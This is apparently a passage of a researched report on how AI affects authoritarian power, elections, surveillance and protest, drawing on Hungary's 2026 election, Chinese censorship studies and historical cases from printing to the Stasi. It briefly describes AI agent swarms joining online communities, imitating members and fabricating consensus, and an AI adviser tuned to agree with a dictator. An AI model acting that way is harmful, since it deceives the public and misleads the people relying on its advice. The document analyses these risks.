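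The documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell than of what it achieved. Schneier (2025) points out in *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* that companies compete for propaganda contracts, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Defense One (2025) reports signs that GoLaxy worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, but no public confirmation that the government controls it directly. In Taiwan, the party GoLaxy wanted to weaken kept the presidency but lost its majority in parliament, and neither result shows whether GoLaxy's messages affected the vote. GoLaxy also collected data on American lawmakers, although Firstpost reports that nobody has observed a direct campaign in the United States.

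A covert campaign could help an incumbent without changing anyone's view of the government. People deciding whether to protest have to guess how many others agree with them, and they often rely on what they read online. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of AI agents could join online communities, imitate their members and fabricate consensus.

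Suppose 1,000 people read a local forum but only 50 post there, half of them for the government and half against. If 50 AI accounts join and all support the government, 75 of the 100 active accounts will support it. A reader who opposes the government may then feel they are in a small minority and keep quiet, which would make opposition look even rarer.

The persuasion experiments would miss this effect because they measure people's own opinions, not their guesses about other people's. But nobody has shown that it works across a whole country. The security researcher Olejnik argues that an operation of this kind could run cheaply on a laptop and leave no clear trail. Getting people to read what the accounts post is harder, especially in groups whose members know each other offline. Lawfare notes that platforms have cut back the teams that look for fake accounts, so detection may be getting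 harder too.

### Hungary's election of April 2026

In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, used AI-generated video heavily before an election. Fidesz had governed for sixteen years and dominated much of the country's media. Its main challenger was TISZA, led by Péter Magyar. Fidesz told voters that a TISZA government would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine.

Political Capital's *Synthetic Influence* found that Fidesz and organisations close to it used AI video more than any other political group. One realistic clip showed a young girl waiting for her father to come home from a war, then showed him being captured and executed. Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video* describes a clip Orbán shared, openly presented as fiction, in which the president of the European Commission phones Magyar and orders him to send money to Ukraine. The campaign also involved deception that did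 not depend on AI video, such as the fabricated party platforms and invented news stories that Desmarais (2026) reports.

According to Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail*, the clip of the girl had 714,000 views on the page of Fidesz's Budapest branch and 842,000 on the party's main page. The total equals about a fifth of the number of eligible voters, though it includes repeat views. In a survey, 73% of social media users said they had come across manipulative AI-generated political content. It misled more than a third of those who saw it and left about half unsure whether it was real.

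TISZA beat Fidesz and its ally, winning 55.8% of the domestic party-list vote to their 36.3% and 141 of the 199 seats to their 52. Political Capital's *Citizen Election Report 2026* (2026) puts turnout at a record 79.56%.

The campaign's main message also failed to spread. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. Most government supporters accepted the claim that Ukraine and the West were trying to pull Hungary into the war, but 62% of the wider public rejected it. Orbán had won in 2022 with a very similar message, before convincing AI video existed. That suggests the message's success depended more on circumstances than on the technology.

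Many of those circumstances had changed. Voters were angry about living standards, corruption and public services, and they now had an alternative, TISZA, that looked able to win. By June 2025, more people expected a TISZA victory than a Fidesz one. Leaked conversations between Hungarian and Russian officials undermined Orbán's claim to defend national sovereignty.

Fidesz had also lost its main way of paying for attention when Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the European Union in autumn 2025. In the first nine months of that year, Fidesz and its allies had spent €9.2 million on those platforms, 87% of all political ad spending on them in Hungary. Some AI videos got through the filters, but not enough to make up for the loss.

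The election shows that a large AI video campaign was not enough to keep this government in power. Nobody knows how Hungarians would have voted without the videos, so the result does not show how many votes they won or lost. A one-point effect, like the one in the basic income experiment, would be impossible to detect in a defeat by almost twenty points but could decide a close race. The videos may even have lost Fidesz votes. In Political Capital's survey, 90% of people called the political use of such material unacceptable, though people can disapprove of a video and still find it frightening. Tech Policy Press' *Orbán's Hungary defeat shows disinformation is not a political magic trick* warns against treating either a victory or a defeat as proof of what disinformation can do.

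### Whether fears about elections were overblown

Before Hungary voted, Simon and Altay (2025) argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, that people overestimate AI's effect on elections. The disasters that many commentators predicted for 2024 did not happen, and traditional sources of influence mattered more than AI. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, an excerpt from the paper, gives several reasons: persuading large numbers of people is hard with any tool, campaigns struggle to reach the right audience, and using AI to tailor messages to small groups of voters adds little.

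Other research from that period supports them. The Alan Turing Institute studied more than 100 national elections held since 2023 and found AI interference in just 19, according to Government Technology. It compared election results with opinion polls and found no clear sign that AI had changed the results. But polls are too imprecise to reveal a shift of one or two points, and the count of 19 excludes any interference that went undetected.

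Later results weaken the case for doubting that AI is especially persuasive, since it now beats champion debaters and campaign advertisements. But they strengthen the argument about reach. Velez and colleagues controlled the chatbot and had a favourable topic and paid users, yet still could not get their message to 40% of the people they wanted to persuade.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, now accepts that models have become very good at persuasion, but argues that turning this into real influence is harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, yet evidence of large effects outside experiments is missing.

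AI persuasion could reach more people if more of them asked chatbots political questions, but so far few do. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

The Knight Institute argument is about elections, in which a campaign usually has to persuade many thousands of people. The outcome of an upheaval can depend on far fewer, such as army officers. A government worried about its officers' loyalty knows who they are and can already send them messages, so it can reach them more easily than a campaign can reach voters. No one knows whether a chatbot could persuade a wavering officer to obey. Researchers have shown that AI can persuade people to give away part of a £1 bonus, but obeying an order to fire on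 a crowd is a much bigger decision.

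## How AI can mislead rulers and help their opponents

A government has to identify wavering officers before it can win them over, but officers and ordinary citizens in a repressive state have good reason to hide their doubts. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so a powerful ruler may know very little about how much danger he is in. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in 1998.

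Nicolae Ceauşescu had reason to expect applause when he called his last rally in Bucharest. In August 1968, tens of thousands of people had cheered him in the same square for denouncing the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. But by 1989 most Romanians had learned to keep their opinions to themselves, and he seems to have discovered how unpopular he was only when the crowd began to jeer.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, turned Wintrobe's idea into a model. A ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both watch how the public behaves. A popular ruler always gets cheers, and an unpopular one gets them with probability q, which rises as the regime becomes more repressive. If the chance that he is popular was p to begin with, then after the cheers it is

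p / [p + (1 − p)q]

The ruler can mobilise his security forces, which always works but costs something, or he can trust that the public's cheers are sincere. Mobilising costs less in more repressive regimes, because the forces are already on the payroll. Suppose p is 40%, and the opposition challenges an unprepared ruler when it thinks the chance that he is unpopular is above 30%.

| Regime | Chance that an unpopular ruler gets cheers | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Cost of mobilising, as a share of the value of power | What happens after cheers |
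|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 87% | 90% | The opposition believes the cheers and stays at home |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 50% | The ruler gambles, the opposition challenges, and he falls 43% of the time |
| Severe | 90% | 43% | 20% | The ruler mobilises, whether or not he needs to |

Wintrobe concluded that more power should make a dictator less secure, but in this example a moderately repressive ruler is in the most danger. The most repressive ruler knows least about what people think, but he only loses money as a result and stays in office. AI that told a ruler privately and accurately what people thought would therefore help the moderate regime most, since it could stop risking its hold on power on guesses. Gehlbach and colleagues show that such a ruler can also reduce the danger somewhat by holding partly competitive elections, because a win discourages the opposition even if it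 is partly due to fraud.

### How fear gets into the data

Rulers who use a language model to monitor social media can underestimate discontent, because the model can read only what people choose to post. Suppose 400 of a town's 1,000 social media users are angry with the government, and one in ten of them dares to say so. A system that counts critical posts finds 40 critics and reports 4% discontent. If the police arrest a few critics and half of the 40 go quiet, the reported figure falls to 2%, although the arrests have probably made people angrier. A ruler who trusts that figure may decide that arrests work, or that he can safely cut the bread subsidy.

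To estimate how many people are angry from the number who speak up, an analyst needs to know what share of angry people speak. That share changes with every crackdown, and nobody can measure it without knowing what the silent people think.

The same silence affects the text AI learns from. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained word embeddings on Baidu Baike, which is censored, and on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which is uncensored but regularly blocked in China. Word embeddings represent each word as numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The two sets linked very different adjectives to democracy, freedom and collective action, and software built on either set would inherit those links. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes how censored text gets into the AI that democracies build, and how text from democracies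 helps autocracies build tools for repression.

Eddie Yang has tested part of this argument. According to Farrell (2023) in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI censors less accurately as repression increases. The loss is worst in political crises, when people suddenly write things they had been keeping to themselves, so the model has seen few examples. Adding more censored posts hardly helped. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped considerably, because open societies were supplying the examples that censorship had removed.

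Foreign posts are an imperfect substitute, because people inside China use puns and coded phrases that people abroad often don't. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) gives this as one reason Chinese platforms still employ human censors to judge ambiguous posts. Protesters in 2022 held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words for a filter to catch. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly so that they don't give censors new examples of coded language.

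Yang's experiment measured how well a model finds sensitive posts. It did not test whether the model's mistakes lead to rulers receiving falsely reassuring reports, though that is a reasonable inference. The experiment also predates today's language models, which were trained on a great deal of uncensored text and can often work out a new pun from its context, so the problem should be smaller now. Margaret Roberts still took it seriously in a 2026 interview with Rory Truex (*Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*), partly because an AI that a government has trained to avoid politics may be bad at politics when the government needs its help. A security ministry could presumably get a version without those restrictions.

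### Officials who report good news

Officials, like citizens, hide things from rulers. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argued that AI could make dictators' decisions worse, contrary to the common view that China's mass of data would give it an advantage. As Farrell explains the reasoning, officials whose careers depend on a number will manipulate it, and a model trained on manipulated numbers will reproduce the distortion. Its errors can then reinforce themselves. If a model wrongly marks a district as disloyal, police go there and make arrests, which become new evidence of disloyalty. Democracies have this problem too, but their journalists, courts and opposition parties may point it out. Farrell calls these "plausibility claims", which is a fair description because the essay did not test them.

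*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) adds that the direction of the error depends on what leaders want to hear. Officials suppress alerts when leaders demand stability and inflate them when leaders demand vigilance. Companies have their own reasons to overstate the reliability of the systems they sell.

China's health codes showed how local officials can falsify the data in a monitoring system. During the pandemic, an app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could stop them from travelling. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to keep them from protesting over their frozen deposits. Anyone in Beijing who used the codes to track infections would have been misled about Henan, and the public had less reason to trust the app after learning what had happened. However, the codes relied on fairly simple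 rules, so this is evidence about officials more than about AI.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator, so he chooses loyal advisers over competent ones and makes worse decisions. AI might ease that choice, because he could get competent advice from an AI model without empowering a potential rival. But engineers who fear him may build or adjust the AI model to agree with him.

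### What people do when they say nothing

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the opposite case in 2018. He argued that governments would collect data on what people do as well as what they say, and that machine learning would turn the concentration of information from a weakness of twentieth-century dictatorships into a strength. A frightened person can easily post praise for the president, but faking years of travel, spending and phone contacts is much harder. If thousands of people start withdrawing their savings or downloading software that gets around censorship, a government can learn that they are worried without reading anything they write.

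Autocracies already look for ways to learn what their own censorship hides from them. Some run opinion polls that only officials may read. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), China leaves the internet open enough to inform the central government about problems, while preventing people from using it to organise.

Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that people also change their behaviour once they know somebody is watching. They leave their phones at home, or meet in person. A deeper difficulty is that people may not know whether they will join a revolt until the day it happens, because their choice depends on how many others they see joining. Purchase records cannot reveal that choice before people have made it.

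There is little direct evidence on whether behavioural data can predict unrest in a frightened population. Researchers have tested the data problem on censorship, but nobody seems to have run a comparable test on unrest. Chinese police purchases of face recognition were followed by less unrest, which suggests that a government can stop known organisers without understanding public opinion. But surveillance did not prevent China's blank-paper protests of November 2022 or Iran's uprising of January 2026, though both governments survived. For now, AI seems much better at finding particular people than at estimating how many would turn against a ruler if they stopped being afraid.

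### AI in the hands of opponents

Opponents use the same technology, and it does some jobs well that they could never afford to pay for. In June 2024, when Kenya's government proposed a long and technical tax bill, the software engineer Kelvin Onkundi built a chatbot called Finance Bill GPT that answered questions about it. People could use it to check for themselves what the bill would do to the price of bread. Young Kenyans organised mass protests, mostly over social media, and crowds stormed parliament. President William Ruto withdrew the bill the next day. Kenyans would surely have been angry about the taxes even without the chatbot.

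The most developed example is in Ukraine, where the government publishes its purchases on an electronic system called ProZorro. Transparency International Ukraine, an anti-corruption group, runs a project named DOZORRO that uses machine learning to flag suspicious tenders in those records. The project also passes complaints from citizens and civic groups to regulators and the police. *AI's Political Impact* reports that since 2017 DOZORRO has reviewed thousands of risky tenders and helped save billions of dollars. Any figure for savings depends on a guess about what the state would otherwise have paid. The project relies on the state to publish the data and act on the complaints, and a government that felt threatened could stop doing either.

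Activists can also turn face recognition on the police. In 2020 Andrew Maximov, a Belarusian developer living in the United States, published a video that appeared to show software identifying masked riot officers. In theory this makes repression harder, since officers who expect to be named may hesitate to beat people, though Alexander Lukashenko is still in power in Belarus. Such software can also expose the wrong person, because it only estimates the hidden part of a face, and even a correct match can put an officer's family in danger.

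Access to AI is closest to equal when a task needs only public information and a general-purpose model, such as reading a budget, translating a leaflet or drafting a legal complaint. Challengers may even gain more from AI here, because ministries already had translators and lawyers. The authorities have an advantage when the task needs private data. A police force can match a face against every driving licence in the country, while activists have to search social media. That advantage grows when someone has to act on the answer, because police can arrest an activist they identify, while activists can publish an officer's name.

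Challengers can lose access to AI when they need it most. An internet shutdown cuts protesters off from any chatbot that runs in a distant data centre, while the security services keep their own networks. An open-weight model on a laptop would still work, though it would usually be weaker. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that both open and closed models carry risks for activists. Many open models come from companies in authoritarian countries and are hard to check for hidden restrictions, and using a closed American model means sending sensitive data to a company that can raise the price or withdraw the service.

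Roberts and her colleague Jennifer Pan told Truex that no new technology is bound to favour rulers or citizens. Observers once expected social media to liberate people, but it has served both organisers and censors. Roberts does think governments benefit as people increasingly get their information from a handful of models, much as they once relied on a few television channels. A government can control a few companies more easily than millions of websites.

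### Graduates without elite jobs

AI may also create opponents. Peter Turchin, who studies why societies break down, argues that popular misery does not produce revolutions unless somebody organises it. The organisers are usually a counter-elite, educated or wealthy people shut out of power. In an essay on ChatGPT and its successors, Turchin contrasts people with advanced degrees, whose jobs AI may replace, with horses. Engines reduced the number of horses in the United States from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960 with little social disruption, because horses have no social power. People with advanced degrees have skills and connections that they could use to organise opposition.

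Turchin worries most about lawyers, a group that has included Robespierre, Lenin, Castro and Gandhi. America had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. About a quarter of their reported starting salaries are near $190,000 and about half are near $60,000, and many of those on the lower salaries owe $160,000 or more for law school. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. He thinks such a surplus usually leads to revolution or civil war, and he expects a decade of severe instability unless governments intervene.

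The Goldman Sachs figure is a forecast of what AI could do, not a count of lost jobs. Turchin told a reader that the better-paid group of new lawyers was shrinking while its salaries kept rising, which fits the idea that the path into the elite is narrowing. But the split between the two groups formed during the 1990s, long before ChatGPT, so AI did not create it. AI could make it worse if law firms hired fewer beginners.

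The link between scarce jobs and revolt is even weaker. The number of American lawyers per head more than doubled in forty years without a revolution. People who never got a job also have no workplace to organise in. Turchin accepts that the number of Americans in the most rebellious age group is now falling, but considers this a secondary factor. One of his readers objected that discontented graduates have no shared vision of a better future to unite them. Turchin also relies on the work of the historian Jack Goldstone, who has since written that he gave ideology too small a role.

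India's student protests in 2026 are closer to what Turchin describes, because they involved young people competing for scarce medical school places. But a leaked exam paper, not AI, triggered the protests, and the students wanted a fair chance of joining the elite more than they wanted to overthrow it.

AI could divide incumbents even if graduates do not protest. Lawyers, civil servants, journalists and managers staff the institutions that keep an elite in place, and many belong to that elite. If AI reduces their income and standing while making the owners of models and data centres far richer, the two groups will want different laws, and the professionals will have money and contacts to fight for theirs. Most dictators who are overthrown fall to insiders, so this split may worry a ruler more than student protests.

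The owners of AI technology could displace older elites without seizing office. The number of companies lobbying on AI in the United States nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025, according to *AI's Political Impact*, and officials sometimes have to ask the companies they regulate to explain what the technology can do. Switching suppliers is expensive, so the possibility that a company might leave gives it leverage even if it never threatens to. Governments still control export licences, access to their markets and their own contracts, as Anthropic found out in 2026. For now, governments and AI companies are more likely to depend on each other, while each tries to reduce its own dependence.

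### Towns that cancelled their cameras

Ordinary voters have had considerable success against Flock Safety, a company that sells cameras that record the number plates of passing cars and lets police forces search one another's records. American towns began to drop Flock in large numbers during 2026. Secure Justice, a Californian group that opposes surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that had done so since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026).

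The count of 214 is probably the most generous one, because Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* combines cancelled contracts with suspensions and decisions not to renew. Its dates are also approximate. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) reports that in July the American Civil Liberties Union put the total at more than 55 localities over the previous year. Flock has said it serves over 5,000 communities, so even 214 would be only about 4% of them. The list does include Los Angeles, whose police department is among the largest in the country.

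The main reason was that residents who had accepted cameras to find stolen cars learned that federal immigration officials might be using the data. Misuse by local police added to the distrust. In early November, Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026), a daily digest of surveillance news, listed several officers accused of abusing number-plate systems, including a former deputy who allegedly ran more than 100 searches on his wife. It also reported that voters in League City, Texas, had voted to reject the cameras.

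Opponents won here because the town councils that sign the contracts are easy to pressure. Councillors face elections and lose little by cancelling, since none of them needs number-plate cameras to stay in power. Flock's critics also came from both left and right. These advantages would not help opponents much in Delhi, where the police answer to the national government, or in Hong Kong, whose police announced the same week that they would add face recognition to the city's camera network.

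Cancelling a contract does not always end the surveillance. Tempe, Arizona, switched off all 33 of its Flock license plate readers in August and decided not to hire another company, but other towns may turn to Flock's competitors (Centers, 2026, *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*). In Excelsior Springs, Missouri, the authorities put bags over their cameras, then disclosed that the cameras were still recording drivers.

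## What earlier elites did with new technologies

American towns have had Flock's cameras for only a few years, so their revolt cannot show how such conflicts usually end. People who write about AI and power therefore look to older technologies. Economists and historians have measured what happened with several of these, and the results don't fully support either optimists or pessimists. Optimists often cite the printing press, which helped Protestants break the Catholic Church's religious monopoly in western Europe, while pessimists can cite Nazi radio.

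### Printing and forbidden books

Printing reached Venice in 1469. A few years later Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe, complained to the city's ruler that printers were ruining scribes like him and selling racy books so cheaply that young girls were reading Ovid. The ruler ignored him, according to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*.

The Church worried more about heretical books than about Ovid's, and it first tried to control them with permits and penalties. In 1479 Pope Sixtus IV let the University of Cologne punish people who printed or sold heretical books. In 1501 Alexander VI told bishops and inquisitors to stop forbidden printing in Cologne and three other German cities. In 1502 Spain's monarchs began requiring a permit to print or import books. These measures did not stop Martin Luther's writings from spreading after 1517, so the authorities turned to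 publishing lists of banned books. The University of Paris issued one in 1544, and Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index of forbidden books in 1559. The Index condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion and were banned only because their authors had left the Catholic faith.

The Church also used the press. Paolo Sachet argues in *Publishing for the Popes* (2015) that historians have paid too little attention to this because they have concentrated on censorship. Printers could profit greatly from official approval. Christophe Plantin of Antwerp published more than forty editions of an approved prayer book, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*.

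*Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2018) tested whether the lists worked. It matched the forbidden authors to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650, then compared listed and unlisted authors before and after each list came out. After the Paris list, the chance that printers in a nearby city published a listed author in a given decade fell by 23%. Most of the other lists also had an effect, usually a stronger one within the issuing authority's territory. Spain's list made little difference, probably because the Inquisition had already frightened printers away from such authors.

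The damage extended beyond the banned books. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* (Comino, Galasso and Graziano, 2024) compared Venetian printing firms that had published soon-to-be-banned books with firms that had not. After 1559, the exposed firms' output fell by about 50% relative to the others. About half of that gap came from the exposed firms printing less and half from their rivals printing more. The exposed firms also closed sooner and became less likely to publish living, unbanned writers. The steepest decline was in non-religious books, although the Church's objections were religious.

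Censorship also changed what authors chose to write. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) uses data on Italian scholars to build a model in which authors choose between safe and unorthodox work. In the model, censoring 18% of unorthodox books cut the share of unorthodox authors from 52% in the early sixteenth century to 29% two centuries later. Without censorship, scholars' average output would have been 43% higher on a logarithmic scale, which is not the same as 43% more books. About half of the loss came from scholars moving to safer subjects. These estimates depend on the model because nobody can observe how much Italian scholars would have produced without censorship.

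Cities that ignored the lists of forbidden books may have benefited. Becker and colleagues found that when a city printed twice as many forbidden books, about 3% more famous people moved there in the next decade. But a city that tolerated these books probably tolerated other things that scholars liked, so the books themselves may not have attracted the newcomers.

This history suggests that censorship can work even when people can get around it. Determined readers could still get Luther's books, yet Italian printers and scholars changed what they produced. Companies that run chatbots under vague political rules have a similar reason to avoid whole subjects, including ones nobody has forbidden. But the Church could not control Protestant cities, and a government today cannot easily control an open-weight model on a foreign computer.

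### Railways, factories and the fear of losing power

Some rulers tried to hold back new technologies. The Habsburg emperor Francis I restricted new factories in Vienna and resisted steam railways, and the Russian tsar Nicholas I limited factories in Moscow and built few railways. Both worried that industry would gather poor workers in cities, where they might revolt.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that elites block a new technology when they expect to lose more from a weaker hold on power than they would gain from growth. A ruler could let the economy grow and tax the gains, but new technology can erode the advantages that keep an elite in office, and an elite that loses office can no longer tax anything. They call this the political replacement effect.

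Suppose an elite earns 100 without railways and 130 with them, but only if it keeps power.

| The elite's position | Chance of keeping power without railways | Chance with railways | Expected income without | Expected income with | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 100% | 98% | 100 | 127 | Build |
| Few rivals, but vulnerable | 95% | 60% | 95 | 78 | Block |
| Strong competition | 50% | 45% | 50 | 59 | Build |

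Elites block railways when they are neither secure nor already facing strong competition. Secure elites have little to fear from railways, while those facing strong competition have little security left to protect, and voters or rivals may punish them for failing to build. Acemoglu and Robinson use this pattern to explain why Britain and Germany industrialised earlier than Russia and Austria-Hungary. They also argue that foreign threats make blocking less attractive, because a backward country may lose a war. Russia fought the Crimean War of 1853–56 without a railway south of Moscow, lost, and then started building railways much faster.

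The two emperors are weaker evidence for this theory than they first appear. Although most of his ministers objected, Nicholas approved the railway from St Petersburg to Moscow in 1842, partly because it could carry troops. In 1849 Russia moved soldiers by rail to help the Habsburgs crush the Hungarian revolution. Financial motives may also explain some of the resistance. The economist Vladimir Shchukin notes that landowners could oppose industry because it reduced their rents, even if it did not threaten their political power. Some critics also think Acemoglu and Robinson have chosen and interpreted their historical cases too selectively.

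Still, the theory helps explain why few governments are trying to stop AI. Foreign rivalry pushes them to adopt it, and they can see its uses for policing and administration from the start, whereas Francis mostly saw danger in railways. They can also block one use of AI while encouraging the rest. For example, a Chinese developer can make a chatbot that declines to help with a petition but still writes software for a factory. Francis could not separate the uses of a railway this way, because a line that carried coal and soldiers could also carry revolutionaries.

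### Threshing machines and the Reform Act of 1832

Britain's rulers let machines replace workers and used force against those who resisted. In 1811 and 1812, textile workers known as Luddites began smashing machines that threatened their skilled trades. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. According to Transformer, Britain had perhaps a million textile workers, but never more than a few thousand were active Luddites.

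A larger revolt began in the summer of 1830, when farm labourers in southern England started destroying threshing machines. Threshing by hand had given them work in winter. The revolt became known as the Swing riots, after threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". The courts hanged 19 people and sent nearly 500 to Australia. But two years later, Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which extended the vote and gave seats to growing industrial towns.

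Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether the riots helped bring this about. They counted the riots that took place between the elections of 1830 and 1831 within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. Voters near the riots were more likely to elect politicians who favoured reform. Since the 344,000 voters were mostly people with property, this fits the theory that elites share power when they fear revolution. But some voters may have sympathised with the labourers rather than feared them, and the riot counts cannot distinguish between these motives.

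*What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) complicates this result. It examines how members of Parliament voted on 22 March 1831, when the reform bill survived by a single vote. Peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform played an important role, and some members expected their areas to gain seats. Violence in towns had some influence, but rural violence had no detectable influence. Both results can be true because the members who voted that March had won their seats before most of the riots, and voters who lived near the riots could not respond until the election that spring.

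The labourers who rioted gained very little from the Act. Only about one man in five could vote afterwards, and most of the new voters were middle-class householders. These householders could have led a broader revolt, but now had a reason to defend the system. By bringing more taxpayers into politics, the elite also made it easier to pay for repression. Reformed town councils, which answered to local taxpayers, later raised new taxes for professional police forces.

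This supports the claim that unrest over automation can force political reform, but the reform may not help the people who lost their jobs. If AI threatens lawyers and warehouse workers at the same time, a government may prefer to satisfy the lawyers, who are better placed to organise opposition. The labourers did gain something from the riots themselves. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale afterwards, because many farmers no longer thought them worth the trouble.

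### Radio in Germany

German governments in the 1920s feared that parties would use radio to stir people up, so they supervised it closely. Near the end of the decade they began broadcasting political news that favoured the government. In 1932 the state took full control of the broadcasting companies. When Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, he inherited a radio system that the state already controlled.

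*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with good and bad radio reception. Reception depended largely on hills and the distance to a transmitter, so it was nearly unrelated to local politics. While the Weimar Republic controlled the news, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could listen to it. The effect reversed after about five weeks of Nazi broadcasts from the same transmitters, during the campaign for the election of 5 March 1933, the last in which other parties could compete.

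Nazi police and paramilitaries were also arresting and beating opponents that February, so researchers cannot separate the effect of this repression from that of radio using a national result alone. Comparing places with different radio reception solves most of this problem, as long as the violence was not worse where reception was good.

Radio later helped the Nazis recruit party members, and it led ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities. But the effect depended on what listeners already believed. Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had a long history, and backfired where it had historically been low. Fidesz's war videos in Hungary may have had a similar problem, since most people who didn't support the party rejected the message.

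The German case is strong evidence that a safeguard can become dangerous when someone else gains control of it. The Weimar governments used central control of radio to defend a democracy, and that control made it easier for the Nazis to use radio for their own purposes. An official chatbot, or a rule that lets ministers decide which models are neutral, carries the same risk. AI companies can also change hands, and a new owner could alter a system prompt in an afternoon, whereas the Nazis needed announcers who would read the new scripts.

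### The Stasi's files

East Germany's rulers feared their own citizens, who had risen against them in June 1953 and had been stopped only by Soviet tanks. They used the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, to watch them. By 1989 it had about 91,000 staff and roughly 180,000 informants in a country of 16 million. It tapped telephones, opened letters and filled more than 100 kilometres of shelves with files.

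The harm from Stasi surveillance continued after East Germany ceased to exist. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2020) compared neighbouring areas on either side of East Germany's internal borders, where the Stasi had recruited informants at different rates. After reunification, people in areas with more informants trusted other people and institutions less. They also had lower incomes, and fewer of them were employed or self-employed. An earlier version, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2015), also found that these areas had fewer patents and larger population losses through the 1990s and 2000s.

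AI surveillance might damage trust less than the Stasi's informers did. East Germans had good reason to stop trusting people when they learned that a colleague or even a husband had reported on them. If the smaller loss of trust that Xu found with digital surveillance holds over decades, the Stasi's long-term harm is a poor guide to the harm from cameras and language models.

All this information did not save the regime. On 31 August 1989 the head of the Stasi, Erich Mielke, asked his commanders whether an uprising like that of 1953 might break out the next day. One colonel assured him that it would not, because they were there to prevent it. But Stasi reports had also described public anger in some detail, so ignorance only partly explains the regime's collapse. Thousands of East Germans soon escaped through Hungary, which had opened its border. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through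 Leipzig. Armed police and soldiers were waiting, but Berlin gave no clear order to attack, and local commanders let the march go ahead. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

The Soviet Union had made clear that its troops would not step in this time. East Germany's leaders would have had to order their own forces to shoot a very large crowd, without knowing whether the forces would obey or what would happen next. A better database would not have settled either question. The Stasi is therefore good evidence that knowing enough about its citizens does not make a government safe. It is weaker evidence that surveillance fails, because the regime lasted forty years and faced very little open opposition for most of them.

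### Television in Peru

President Alberto Fujimori of Peru kept elections, courts and private media, but his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, secretly bribed people involved in all three. Montesinos wanted Fujimori to win a third term in 2000 and feared anyone who could expose or block the plan. He kept receipts, had people sign contracts, and filmed many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to work out which check on the government worried him most.

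| Recipients | Typical monthly bribe | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 each | Less than $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 each | About $250,000, a rough estimate for all judges |
| Television channels | $1.5 million for the largest, about $500,000 each for two others | More than $3 million |

Television owners were already rich, so a few thousand dollars would not have tempted them. McMillan and Zoido think there were two deeper reasons for the difference in bribes: Montesinos needed only some of the politicians, but he needed every popular channel. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so ten more gave him a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties and five more to stay where they were and inform on their colleagues. With a couple of votes to spare, no single member could demand a fortune. But one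 honest news programme could expose him, so each owner could demand a large share of what total control was worth.

The other reason is that television helps citizens act together. When a scandal is on the evening news, they know about it and know that millions of others do too. At a meeting in 1999, a general said, "If we do not control the television we do not do anything."

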